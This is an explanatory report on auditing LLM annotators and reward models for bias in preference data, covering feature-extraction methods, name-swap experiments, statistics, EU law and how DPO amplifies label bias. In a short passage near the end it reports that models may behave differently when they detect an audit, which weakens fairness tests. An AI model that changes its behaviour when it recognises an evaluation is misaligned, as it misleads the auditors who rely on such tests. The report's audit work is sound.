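where κ is Cohen's kappa, calculated on the relevant pairs. The toolkit shuffles the responses before Gemini sees them, so chance agreement is 50% and κ equals 2 × accuracy − 1. In the example with ten pairs, κ is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and the strength is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The same figure comes from subtracting wrong predictions from correct ones and dividing by all the pairs: (3 − 1) / 10. Strength is therefore the ranking score from Inverse Constitutional AI, expressed as a share of the dataset.

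Strength is a good measure of how much a trait shapes a dataset overall, but a poor one for finding rare biases. It can never exceed relevance, so a trait that appears in 2% of pairs has a strength of at most 0.02, even if it decides every one of those labels. Numbered lists in AlpacaEval have a strength of about 0.06, though they decide a much smaller share of the labels in the pairs where they appear. An auditor looking for societal bias should therefore also sort the traits by accuracy and check the number of relevant pairs.

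Findeis and colleagues applied the toolkit to 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled every pair. The table gives the strength of four traits. The two figures for each human group come from separate sets of labels, and the margins of error are at most 0.02.

| Trait of the preferred response | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
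| Longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured the same traits as people did, but more strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts.

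A more consistent annotator would also produce higher figures. If someone labelled a tenth of the pairs at random, the strength of every trait would fall by about a tenth. But the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the non-experts varies by trait. GPT-4 Turbo's figure is about 3% higher for length, 14% higher for structured formatting, and more than a third higher for formal language. Consistency alone can't explain that variation, so GPT-4 Turbo probably did give formality extra weight. On length, its preference was stronger than the experts' but about the same as the non-experts'.

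These are among the five traits on which the annotators differed most, so they overstate the typical gap. Gemini also classified which responses were more formal, and its criteria may be closer to GPT-4 Turbo's than to people's. The result covers one annotator, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-4 Turbo's labels would still push a reward model towards formal language more strongly than the human labels would. This could put responses in informal or non-standard English at a greater disadvantage, although the study didn't test dialect.

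### Features learned from the responses

Inverse Constitutional AI depends on an LLM identifying the right difference in a single pair. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an algorithm to find recurring differences, then uses an LLM to describe them.

An embedding model converts each response in a pair into 1,536 numbers that represent its content, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then judges which response the description fits better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers drop the feature if these judgments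 don't correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Only the last step uses the labels. It estimates the weight of each feature with a regression, as in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, here after accounting for the difference in word count.

Movva and colleagues distinguish between "measurable" preferences, which are the ways in which the responses differ, and "expressed" preferences, which are the differences that predict the labels. The distinction helps an auditor interpret a finding of no bias. If every response in a dataset is in standard English, the labels can't show how the annotator treats dialect, and the same annotator may penalise dialect in a dataset that contains it.

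How developers generate responses determines what an audit can measure. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment, another dataset of human choices, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted for diverse values and differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice.

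Preferences also varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, often because users had chosen an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. The same users favoured an informal tone. But when the researchers compared a common set of features across datasets, the largest effect they measured in PRISM was a dislike of informality. A developer who combines these datasets would give a reward model contradictory labels on formality.

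On each of five datasets, the researchers compared the top ten features from their autoencoder with the top ten from an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI. After controlling for length, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena. It tended to find broad principles, while the autoencoder found more specific ones, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

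However, an autoencoder with only 32 features has little capacity for rare content. On Community Alignment, using 128 features raised the number that were distinct and well described from 24 to 72, although a larger share were redundant. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers and non-English prompts, so this analysis could not have found a bias against non-English text. They applied the method to the Tülu 3 mixture, which GPT-4o labelled, but their main analysis covers five datasets of human choices.

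Comparing the features found by such an audit with a reward model shows how much the audit leaves unexplained. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels, but only 30% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Most of what a reward model could learn from that dataset's labels therefore had no readable description, and could include a bias the audit missed.

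The features can also reveal where groups of annotators disagree, without a survey written for that purpose. In Community Alignment, the weight annotators gave to advice about environmental sustainability varied significantly with their politics and country, while the weight they gave to prose over bulleted lists varied with age, gender and education.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) choose features without using the labels. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. The program then removes duplicates and any feature found in fewer than 5% of the texts. To test the remaining features, it gives a smaller language model a list of those that are true of a text and measures how well the model can predict the text's words. It adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the predictions most.

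The researchers then had GPT-4 rate responses on each feature and trained a simple model to predict human preferences from the ratings. With 50 features, the model was 68.1% accurate on Anthropic's dataset and 67.9% on a Reddit dataset. A model based on 14 expert-chosen features reached 68.9% and 65.9%.

Choosing features this way avoids favouring those that happen to match the labels. But Bravansky and colleagues extracted them only from preferred responses. If an annotator rejected every response in a dialect, the dialect would never appear in that sample, so the method couldn't propose it as a feature. An auditor should include rejected responses too.

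### Checking an explanation by editing the responses

All these methods look for patterns in existing labels. With a reward model, an auditor can also edit a response and score it again. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used an LLM to propose candidate biases and refine them over several rounds. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model, favoured made-up content and redundant spacing, which few auditors would have thought to test for. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable rubric.

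*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. To test an explanation, a second LLM adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the first edit raises that response's score and the second edit lowers the other's.

One prompt in the study asks why cattle can fly. Two responses to it scored 0.30 and 7.06, and the proposed explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer the question directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring response raised its score to 3.03, and removing the direct answer from the start of the other lowered its score to 5.75.

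The example also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The weaker response confusingly said that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but are not naturally capable of flight. The added sentence made the response clearer and more accurate as well as more direct, so any of these changes could have raised the score.

Across three reward models, 38–48% of the trained model's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35–38% of those GPT-4o wrote without this training. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter would pass by chance. More than half of the explanations failed, though most probably sounded plausible.

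He and colleagues then used the method on 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six biases:

- padding an answer with extra words
- using polished, prestigious language
- repeating details from the prompt
- adding related topics that the user had not asked about
- sounding decisive
- giving precise estimates of uncertainty

None of the six mentions a social group. An auditor can adapt the editing check to an LLM annotator by asking it for a new label after each edit.

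### Why a good fit is not an explanation

A principle can predict labels without having influenced them. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than others. Movva and colleagues read the response pairs and found that the sustainability advice was usually irrelevant to the prompt, which is a good reason to reject a response. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

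A reward model could still learn this correlation and penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. An auditor can therefore treat a harmful principle that fits the labels as a risk in the dataset, without concluding that the annotator is biased.

Some evidence suggests that the features reflect annotators' reasons. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and an LLM judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. However, a match doesn't prove that the feature decided the label.

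Several different constitutions can also fit the same labels equally well. If the longer response is nearly always the more formal one, "select the longer response" and "select the more formal response" will predict almost the same labels. An auditor can tell which principle matters only from the few pairs where they predict different labels. Repeated runs on similar data can produce different lists of principles. In six runs on AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues found principles favouring verbose or redundant responses in three constitutions and a principle favouring concise ones in one, so an auditor who ran the method once could have reached either conclusion.

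An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the labels are fair. The bias may be missing from the proposed principles, or the test may be too small to detect it. If a principle were relevant to 1% of 13,000 pairs, its accuracy would have a margin of error of almost 9 points, so the audit could easily miss an annotator that rejected a group's responses 55% of the time when 50% would be fair.

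### When the auditor shares the annotator's bias

Language models propose the principles, apply them to the pairs and sometimes decide which ones count as biases. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-5.5 grouped and filtered the candidate biases. If the auditing model has the same bias as the annotator, it may describe that bias as a legitimate standard of quality.

Suppose an annotator model rates African American English (AAE) as unclear. Given 100 pairs of responses with equally good content, one in AAE and one in standard English, it rejects the AAE response 90 times. An auditing model that also rates AAE as unclear could explain these labels with the principle "select the clearer response". Applying this principle, it would choose the standard English response in nearly every pair and match about 90% of the labels. The audit would report a strong and apparently harmless preference for clarity.

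A model's own preferences can also stop it from applying a principle correctly. In the AlpacaEval test with reversed labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same principles as GPT-4o, but its choices matched the labels no more often than chance. An auditing model with this weakness could reject a principle that accurately describes the labels.

Using an auditing model from another company may help, but models from different companies can share biases. Findeis and colleagues gave Claude models the constitution that GPT-4o had written for the reversed labels, and the Claude models followed it better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This shows that other models can understand the principles, but it doesn't show that they would notice the same biases. *Feedback Forensics* checked whether Gemini described responses from its own model family differently, and found a small effect that did not change the paper's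 conclusions. However, the paper measured personality traits, not attitudes to social groups.

Wording the principles precisely protects better against the auditing model's own preferences. Words such as "clear", "professional" and "natural" leave room for those preferences, so an auditor can replace them with features that a program can count or that people can identify reliably, such as numbered lists or a particular grammatical construction in AAE. If the labels closely follow a vague principle, such as preferring the clearer response, people who use the language variety in question should read a sample of the relevant pairs and decide which response is clearer.

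## How should a suspected bias be tested?

The most reliable way to test a suspected bias is to have the LLM annotator relabel the same pairs with only the identity cue changed. Existing labels can give reason to suspect a bias, but they can't show whether the annotator reacted to the cue or to a difference in quality. The example audit here uses an invented dataset whose developer suspects that responses signed with women's names lose to responses signed with men's.

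One LLM annotator labelled all 200,000 pairs in the dataset. Some prompts ask for emails, cover letters or complaints, and the models that wrote the responses often made up a name for the signature.

### Defining the harm

The auditor first writes down which labels would be wrong. An invented signature does not affect how good a letter is, so replacing "James" with "Emma" should not change the label. But if the user's prompt gives the name Maria, a response signed "David" contains a mistake, and the annotator should mark it down. The auditor therefore leaves out prompts that reveal the writer's name or gender.

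The comparison also needs to be exact. Here, the auditor compares letters signed with a woman's name to letters signed with a man's, rather than to unsigned letters, which may seem less complete. Before looking at any labels, the auditor also sets the smallest effect that would still matter, in this case a net shift of one percentage point.

A bias can be worth pursuing because of the decisions it affects, as well as its size. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 506 everyday decisions in which AI agents chose differently depending on the race, gender or politics of the person they played. They showed 500 US adults pairs of these cases and asked which deserved review more. Participants gave more weight to high stakes or broad relevance than to the size of the disparity. A small bias in letters about medical care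 might therefore deserve an audit before a larger one in party invitations.

### What the existing labels can show

A script finds 9,000 pairs in which both responses end with a first name. In 2,400 of them, one name is a woman's and the other a man's. The response with the woman's name wins 1,104 of these, or 46%, with a margin of error of two points. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but it could plausibly come from a difference in quality. If a weaker model in the response pool signs with women's names more often, those responses would lose more often because they are worse.

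A regression can account for some of these differences:

P(A preferred) = σ(βw + γ₁ℓ + γ₂e + γ₃m)

Here w is 1 if response A has the woman's name and −1 if response B does. The other terms are the differences between the two responses in length (ℓ), in factual errors (e) and in the general strength of the models that wrote them (m). Without these controls β is −0.16, which corresponds to the 46% win rate. With them it is −0.08, which means that a response with a woman's name would win 48% of the time against an otherwise equal response, with a 95% interval from 46% to 50%. The controls account for half of the gap from 50%, and the rest could be due to chance.

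The controls must not come from the annotator itself, because its quality ratings could contain the same bias and make the names seem irrelevant.

Even good controls leave a basic problem. Suppose that the annotator's verdict depends on the lead

q₁ − q₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

where q is a response's quality, x is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, and c is the bias. Now add some amount k to the quality of every response with a woman's name, and subtract k from c. The lead stays exactly the same, so the labels fit "good letters and a biased annotator" just as well as "worse letters and a fair annotator". *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point about correcting judges in general: with comparisons alone, the split between bias and quality rests on an assumption. The paper recommends either a set of responses whose quality is known from a trusted source or a paired design, in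 which the same response appears with and without the cue.

### Swapping the names

For the paired design, the auditor draws 7,800 of the 9,000 pairs with two signatures and replaces the names. A script should make the replacements, because a language model asked to rewrite a letter "from a woman" might also change its tone. Audits of image scorers have a similar problem. According to *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), software that generates faces with different skin tones also changes the lighting and composition, and an auditor can mistake a scorer's reaction to those changes for a demographic bias.

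The annotator then labels each pair four times, with the names both ways round and the responses in both orders. The table shows one pair.

| Shown first | Shown second | Annotator chooses | Name on the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, signed Emma | B, signed James | A | Woman's |
| A, signed James | B, signed Emma | A | Man's |
| B, signed James | A, signed Emma | A | Woman's |
| B, signed Emma | A, signed James | B | Woman's |

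An annotator that ignored names and gave consistent answers would choose the woman's name in two of the four prompts, even if it strongly preferred A or always picked the first response. In the example, the annotator chooses the woman's name three times, so its choices on this pair favour women.

Both orders should be tested because a preference for the first response can hide the effect of a name. In the table, response A wins with either name when it comes first. The choice is close enough for the name to change the result only when A comes second. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger annotators still have some position bias, so they should be tested in both orders too.

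The auditor also needs many names, since a model may react to one name for reasons unrelated to gender. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names for each combination of race and sex. The model Gemma 3 12B rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than that of "Greg Baker", but only 0.01 points higher than that of "Todd Walsh", although both names stood for White men. If they had used only "Greg Baker", they might have reported a small bias against White men. For the letters, the auditor could draw at random from 40 women's and 40 men's names that are similar in age, popularity and ethnic association, and keep the surname the same.

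### The placebo and the noise floor

An auditor can use a placebo cue to check whether the test shows a difference where none should exist. The auditor divides the men's names into two arbitrary groups, does the same with the women's names, and repeats the test with these groups in place of the two genders. Any clear difference between the groups would point to a fault in the audit.

The right placebo depends on the cue being tested. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had LLM judges score texts while varying the author labels in the filenames. The labels included a woman's name, Catherine, and, as a placebo, the version tag "v2", which doesn't suggest any author. The judges gave texts higher scores under human names than under the names of language models.

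The auditor also repeats some prompts unchanged to measure the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change by chance. Most models generate text with some randomness, which a number called a seed can fix. If the seed changes between repeats but not between patients, changing the patient can appear to make the model more stable. With race and sex stated, Gemma 3 changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of repeats of the same prompt under a new seed, but in only 5.7% of comparisons between a White man and another patient under a shared seed. When Young and Matthews compared different patients under different seeds, the rate was 19.3%, close to the noise floor.

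### How many pairs are enough?

Pairs whose verdict doesn't change reveal nothing about direction. The test therefore depends on the pairs that tip: if names don't matter, about half should tip each way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true split of p to 1 − p at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many of them:

m = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Suppose that 10% of pairs tip, and that those pairs split 55 to 45 in favour of men. Of every 100 pairs, 5.5 tip towards men and 4.5 towards women, which is the one-point net shift the auditor wants to detect. The formula gives m ≈ 780, so the audit needs about 7,800 pairs. The table gives the results for other splits.

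| Split of the pairs that tip | Net shift | Tipped pairs needed | Total pairs if 10% tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5 to 47.5 | 0.5 points | 3,140 | 31,400 |
| 55 to 45 | 1 point | 780 | 7,800 |
| 60 to 40 | 2 points | 190 | 1,900 |
| 70 to 30 | 4 points | 47 | 470 |

A small audit can find only large biases, because detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many pairs. Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs per dataset in their swap tests. If the swap changed the label on ten of 100 pairs, a split of 8 to 2 or more between the two directions would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 would be significant, so the smallest bias the test could detect would be a net shift of eight percentage points.

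The pairs must all be different. Labelling 780 pairs ten times each gives a more precise result for those 780, but little information about other letters. Young and Matthews had this problem in their first study, which used only six medical cases. When each case counts once, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, and it occurs only if all six cases differ in the same direction. No result could therefore remain significant after correction for testing seven groups of patients. For their second study, they added 50 cases written by clinicians.

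Each additional test raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 36 independent tests on an annotator with no bias, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 84%. The Holm correction holds the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. With k tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

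Both corrections reduce statistical power. If the auditor of the letters tested ten groups and divided the significance level equally between them, detecting a 55 to 45 split would take about 1,330 tipped pairs per test instead of 780. It is better to name one primary test in advance, in this case comparing women's names with men's across all letters, and treat results for particular topics or names as leads to be tested on fresh pairs. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for LLM judges, also recommends confirming results on separate data whenever researchers have tuned or repeatedly inspected a set-up.

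### Asking people

The swap shows that the names changed some verdicts, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right. The auditor therefore asks women and men who write such letters to label 400 of the pairs, 200 where the swap changed the verdict and 200 where it didn't. Half of the panel sees the letters without signatures, which gives a measure of quality that names can't affect. The other half sees the signatures, which shows whether people react to them as the annotator does.

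Suppose the panel, which sees no signatures, is almost evenly divided on 150 of the 200 pairs where changing the name changed the annotator's verdict. Then the name mostly affected close calls, where neither label is clearly wrong by itself, although a consistent tilt across them is still a bias. On the other 50 pairs, the panel clearly prefers one response, so at least one of the annotator's verdicts was wrong.

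People on the panel may share the bias. In one of Alexander and colleagues' cases, agents playing women were more likely than agents playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic. Hiding the signatures avoids this problem for the quality judgements, but the auditor should still report a bias even if the panel finds it believable.

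### Reporting what the audit found

The report should give the size of the effect with an interval, next to the same figures for the placebo.

| Names compared | Pairs that tipped | Split | Net shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | 800 of 7,800 | 452 towards men, 348 towards women | 1.3 points towards men (0.6 to 2.0) |
| Two arbitrary groups | 760 of 7,800 | 389 and 371 | 0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.9) |

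The annotator has a small but clear preference for men's names. Counting changed verdicts would not have revealed it, because the placebo changed almost as many. When two responses are close, the verdict is partly random and often changes anyway. A slight preference alters the direction of many of these changes while adding few new ones.

Across all 31,200 verdicts, the response with the woman's name won 49.6% of the time. In the original labels it won 46%, so the annotator's reaction to the name probably explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap seems to come from which responses carried women's names, so the developer has both a slightly biased annotator and a skewed pool of responses.

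A null result needs as much detail, because "no significant difference" could mean that the annotator is fair or that the audit was too small. To distinguish these, the auditor runs an equivalence test, setting a margin in advance, here one point, and checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within it. If 780 pairs had split 396 to 384, the net shift would be 0.2 points with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7, which rules out a bias of one point in either direction. With ten tipped pairs out of 100, split 5 to 5, the net shift would be zero, but the interval would run from −5 to 5 points, so the audit could not rule out a bias of several points in either direction.

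Young and Matthews' pain audit is a good example of reporting a null result. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a Holm correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients, who received either higher pain ratings or more frequent offers of opioids.

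Young and Matthews then stated what the data could exclude. On the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. The first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, and Young and Matthews describe this as detecting no difference, not as proof that there is none. They also say that they did not preregister the analysis and that they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results.

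Their pilot shows why an audit should also prove that it can detect a difference. The case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models always repeated that number. The differences between patients were exactly zero, but only because these models weren't assessing the pain. An annotator that always picked the longer letter would likewise pass the name test.

### When the audit creates the effect

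*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the form of the question determines the bias an audit finds. It started from Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), in which models divided charitable aid. The models gave Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher ratings when they rated appeals one at a time, but placed some of these groups lower when they ranked appeals side by side.

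Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned contrasts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

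Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge limits to their null result. Black applicants' ratings in hiring were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half the advantage in Lukk's study, and the interval barely excluded zero before correction. In hiring, but not in lending or triage, the equivalence tests ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the published one. Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to test whether their method would detect them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, and the effects in dispute are about that small.

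List order affected the rankings about as much as any demographic difference did. Applicants listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The interval for the gap between these figures includes zero, so order was not reliably the stronger influence. But if an auditor happened to list men first more often than women, an order effect of this size could be mistaken for gender bias. Balancing the order, as in the four prompts for each pair of letters, prevents this.

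In one check that reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points because the schedule that assigned names to applications had given Black names to weaker ones. Under the original wording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. Comparing the same applications reduced the effect to −0.01. The letter audit avoids this error because every response carries both a woman's and a man's name.

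Models may also behave differently when they detect an audit. In *FairFund-Bench*, the typical model gave every claimant an equal share whenever the claimants differed only in race or gender. When their circumstances differed too, equal splits fell to 2% of cases for race and 28% for gender. Lukk concludes that audits with obvious comparisons understate disparities.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that such ties may occur simply because the applications are otherwise identical. Their models ranked these applications as equal every time, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Models also described both kinds of comparison as fairness tests 89% of the time, so the study could not separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of identical content. In either case, a tie between two copies of the same text is weak evidence of fairness. An audit of preference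 labels should keep the original pairs of different responses and place the name inconspicuously in the signature, where it would normally appear.

These studies tested ratings, rankings and decisions about people, not choices between two AI responses, so their effect sizes don't apply to preference labels. Anyone auditing preference labels could still make the same design errors, because they also have to assign names, order the texts and decide whether to allow ties.

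### Rating scales that produce false differences

Many developers build preference pairs from scores, as UltraFeedback does. A scale with a lowest and highest score can make a bias seem to depend on things that don't affect it. Suppose an annotator scores letters from 1 to 5 and takes off one point for a woman's name and one for a name common among Black Americans, so that the two penalties add up.

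| Name on the letter | Score before the limit | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| White man's | 2 | 2 |
| White woman's | 1 | 1 |
| Black man's | 1 | 1 |
| Black woman's | 0 | 1 |

A Black name lowers a man's recorded score by one point but leaves a woman's unchanged. An auditor might report that race matters only for men, although the annotator applies the same penalty to everyone. The woman's score can't fall because it is already 1, the lowest on the scale. With better letters that score near the top, the upper limit could distort the comparison in the opposite direction.

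*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) studies models that answer psychological questionnaires in the role of different people. Rounding to a limited scale made attributes appear to interact even when their effects simply added together. Methods that changed one attribute at a time flagged hundreds of combinations, but only 3% of them also passed the paper's own test for an interaction.

Treating the steps of the scale as equal causes an error that more data doesn't fix. Yamauchi (2020) explains in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* that the difference between two ordered categories has no well-defined meaning. The step from 1 to 2 may represent a different change in quality than the step from 4 to 5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a statistical model that estimates the size of each step and how strict each judge is.

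A judge's scoring habits can have the same effect as the limits of the scale. In *CoMPASS* (2026), two LLM judges scored chatbots on whether they encouraged users to treat them as companions. One judge rarely gave a 0, so its average for the control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the other. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically. But the tests measured how far scores rose above the controls, and in 7 of 24 comparisons they disagreed on the direction of the effect.

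*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing only the rating scale changed the scores models gave the same texts. On scales that ran from negative to positive numbers, models seemed to read 0 as "not toxic" and put many more texts in the high-toxicity category. The paper recommends repeating an analysis on several scales.

An auditor can avoid scores by asking the annotator to choose between two responses, but a bias's effect on the win rate depends on how close the responses are in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a name that lowers a response's underlying score by half a point reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 38% against an otherwise equal response. If the response leads by three points, the same penalty reduces its chance only from 95% to 92%. An auditor who found a larger effect in cover letters than in complaints would have to check whether the cover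 letters were closer in quality.

### Different tests, different rankings

A developer may want to use an audit to choose the least biased annotator. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten published or purpose-built tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight tests detected bias. On the other two, which ask about stereotypes directly, the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

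The eight tests did not rank the models consistently by bias. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.07, no better than chance (p = 0.83). With nine models, the study could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. Leaving out the researchers' own test made almost no difference.

Part of the problem is that the tests were short, with 12 to 40 items each, and the models were similar. Guey and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking would take about 38 items for their hiring test, 248 for one that analyses descriptions of people, and 1,000 for one in which models agree or disagree with statements. When they added six weaker models, several tests became more internally consistent, but the tests' results still didn't match one another. This suggests that the tests measure different things, although the hiring test wasn't run on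 the weaker models.

The direction of the bias depended on the task. Models tended to pick the woman when they had to choose between equal candidates. In a separate test of social class, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. But models followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely or worked out whom a pronoun referred to.

None of the ten tests asked for preference labels, but labelling also involves forced choices. A model might therefore favour women in its labels yet write stereotyped responses, in which case testing one behaviour would give the wrong idea of the other. To compare annotators, a developer should run the same name swap on each, using the actual labelling prompt and the same pairs.

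Refusals should be reported separately. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question in the hiring test, saying that names alone were no basis for a decision. Counting these refusals as neutral would give the model a good score for not answering, and dropping them would hide what may be the right response. In a labelling audit, a refusal usually removes the pair from the dataset. If the model refuses more often when a pair includes one group's names, the dataset will have fewer examples of that group, even if the model never ranks them lower in the pairs it does label.

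### What EU law asks about training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education and access to essential services.

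The article lists annotation and labelling among the practices it covers, so it seems to include preference labels that a provider uses to train a high-risk system. A dataset for a general chatbot doesn't fall under the article just because its labels may be biased. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test or set a threshold.

The 2024 text set a starting date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider should check which date is now in force.

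## What does training on biased labels do, and can it be corrected?

Training can turn a moderate bias in preference labels into an almost complete one. In one experiment, the average simulated annotator would choose an answer signed with a woman's name over an equally good one signed with a man's name 73% of the time. After training on these labels, a model that had used both kinds of name about equally often gave women's names a probability of 96%. Developers can undo much of this, but only for a bias they have already identified. They also have to decide what the right rate is, because the labels don't determine it.

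### How training amplifies a bias

Suppose that an annotator adds a fixed amount b to the score of every response with some attribute, such as a woman's name in the signature. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(Y₁ preferred to Y₂ | X) = σ(r(X, Y₁) + b·d₁ − r(X, Y₂) − b·d₂)

Here r is the actual quality of a response, and d is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. If two responses are equally good and only the first has the attribute, the annotator chooses the first with probability σ(b). For b = 1 this is 73%, or odds of 2.7 to 1.

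Ordinary DPO has no separate term for the bias, so it treats r + b·d as quality. The model that best solves its penalised problem gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(Y | X) × exp([r(X, Y) + b·d] / β)

Now compare two versions of the same answer, Y with the attribute and Y′ without it. Their quality is equal, so r cancels:

π(Y | X) / π(Y′ | X) = e^(b/β) × π_ref(Y | X) / π_ref(Y′ | X)

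Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the attribute by e^(b/β). The table shows the result for a model that starts at 50%.

| Annotator's choice between equal responses | Bias b | Model's rate, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 73% | 88% | 99.995% |

The model ends up with the annotator's preference when β = 1, but when β = 0.1, the value in the experiments below, the bias grows tenfold in log-odds. The first row matches the letter example, where the annotator would prefer a man's name to a woman's 52% of the time after controlling for quality. A model trained to the optimum on those labels would sign with a man's name 69% of the time. The same amplification makes preference training effective, because real differences in quality also grow tenfold.

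### A test with signed answers

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested this on a dataset with a known bias. The dataset had 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, most of them signed with names from earlier studies of discrimination. The 89 first names signalled both gender and race (White or Black). About a fifth of the pairs contained the same answer twice, under names that differed only in gender or only in race.

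A formula chose between the signed answers, not a person or language model. It combined GPT-4's original quality scores with the biases of 60 simulated annotators, then drew their votes at random from the resulting probabilities. The average bias was 1.00 towards women's names and 1.13 towards names common among Black Americans. The annotators formed three groups of 20, one of which was biased against names common among Black Americans.

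The table gives the probability of each kind of name in the signature before preference training, after ordinary DPO, and after DPO with a correction.

| Model | Women's names: before | DPO | Corrected | Black-coded names: before | DPO | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
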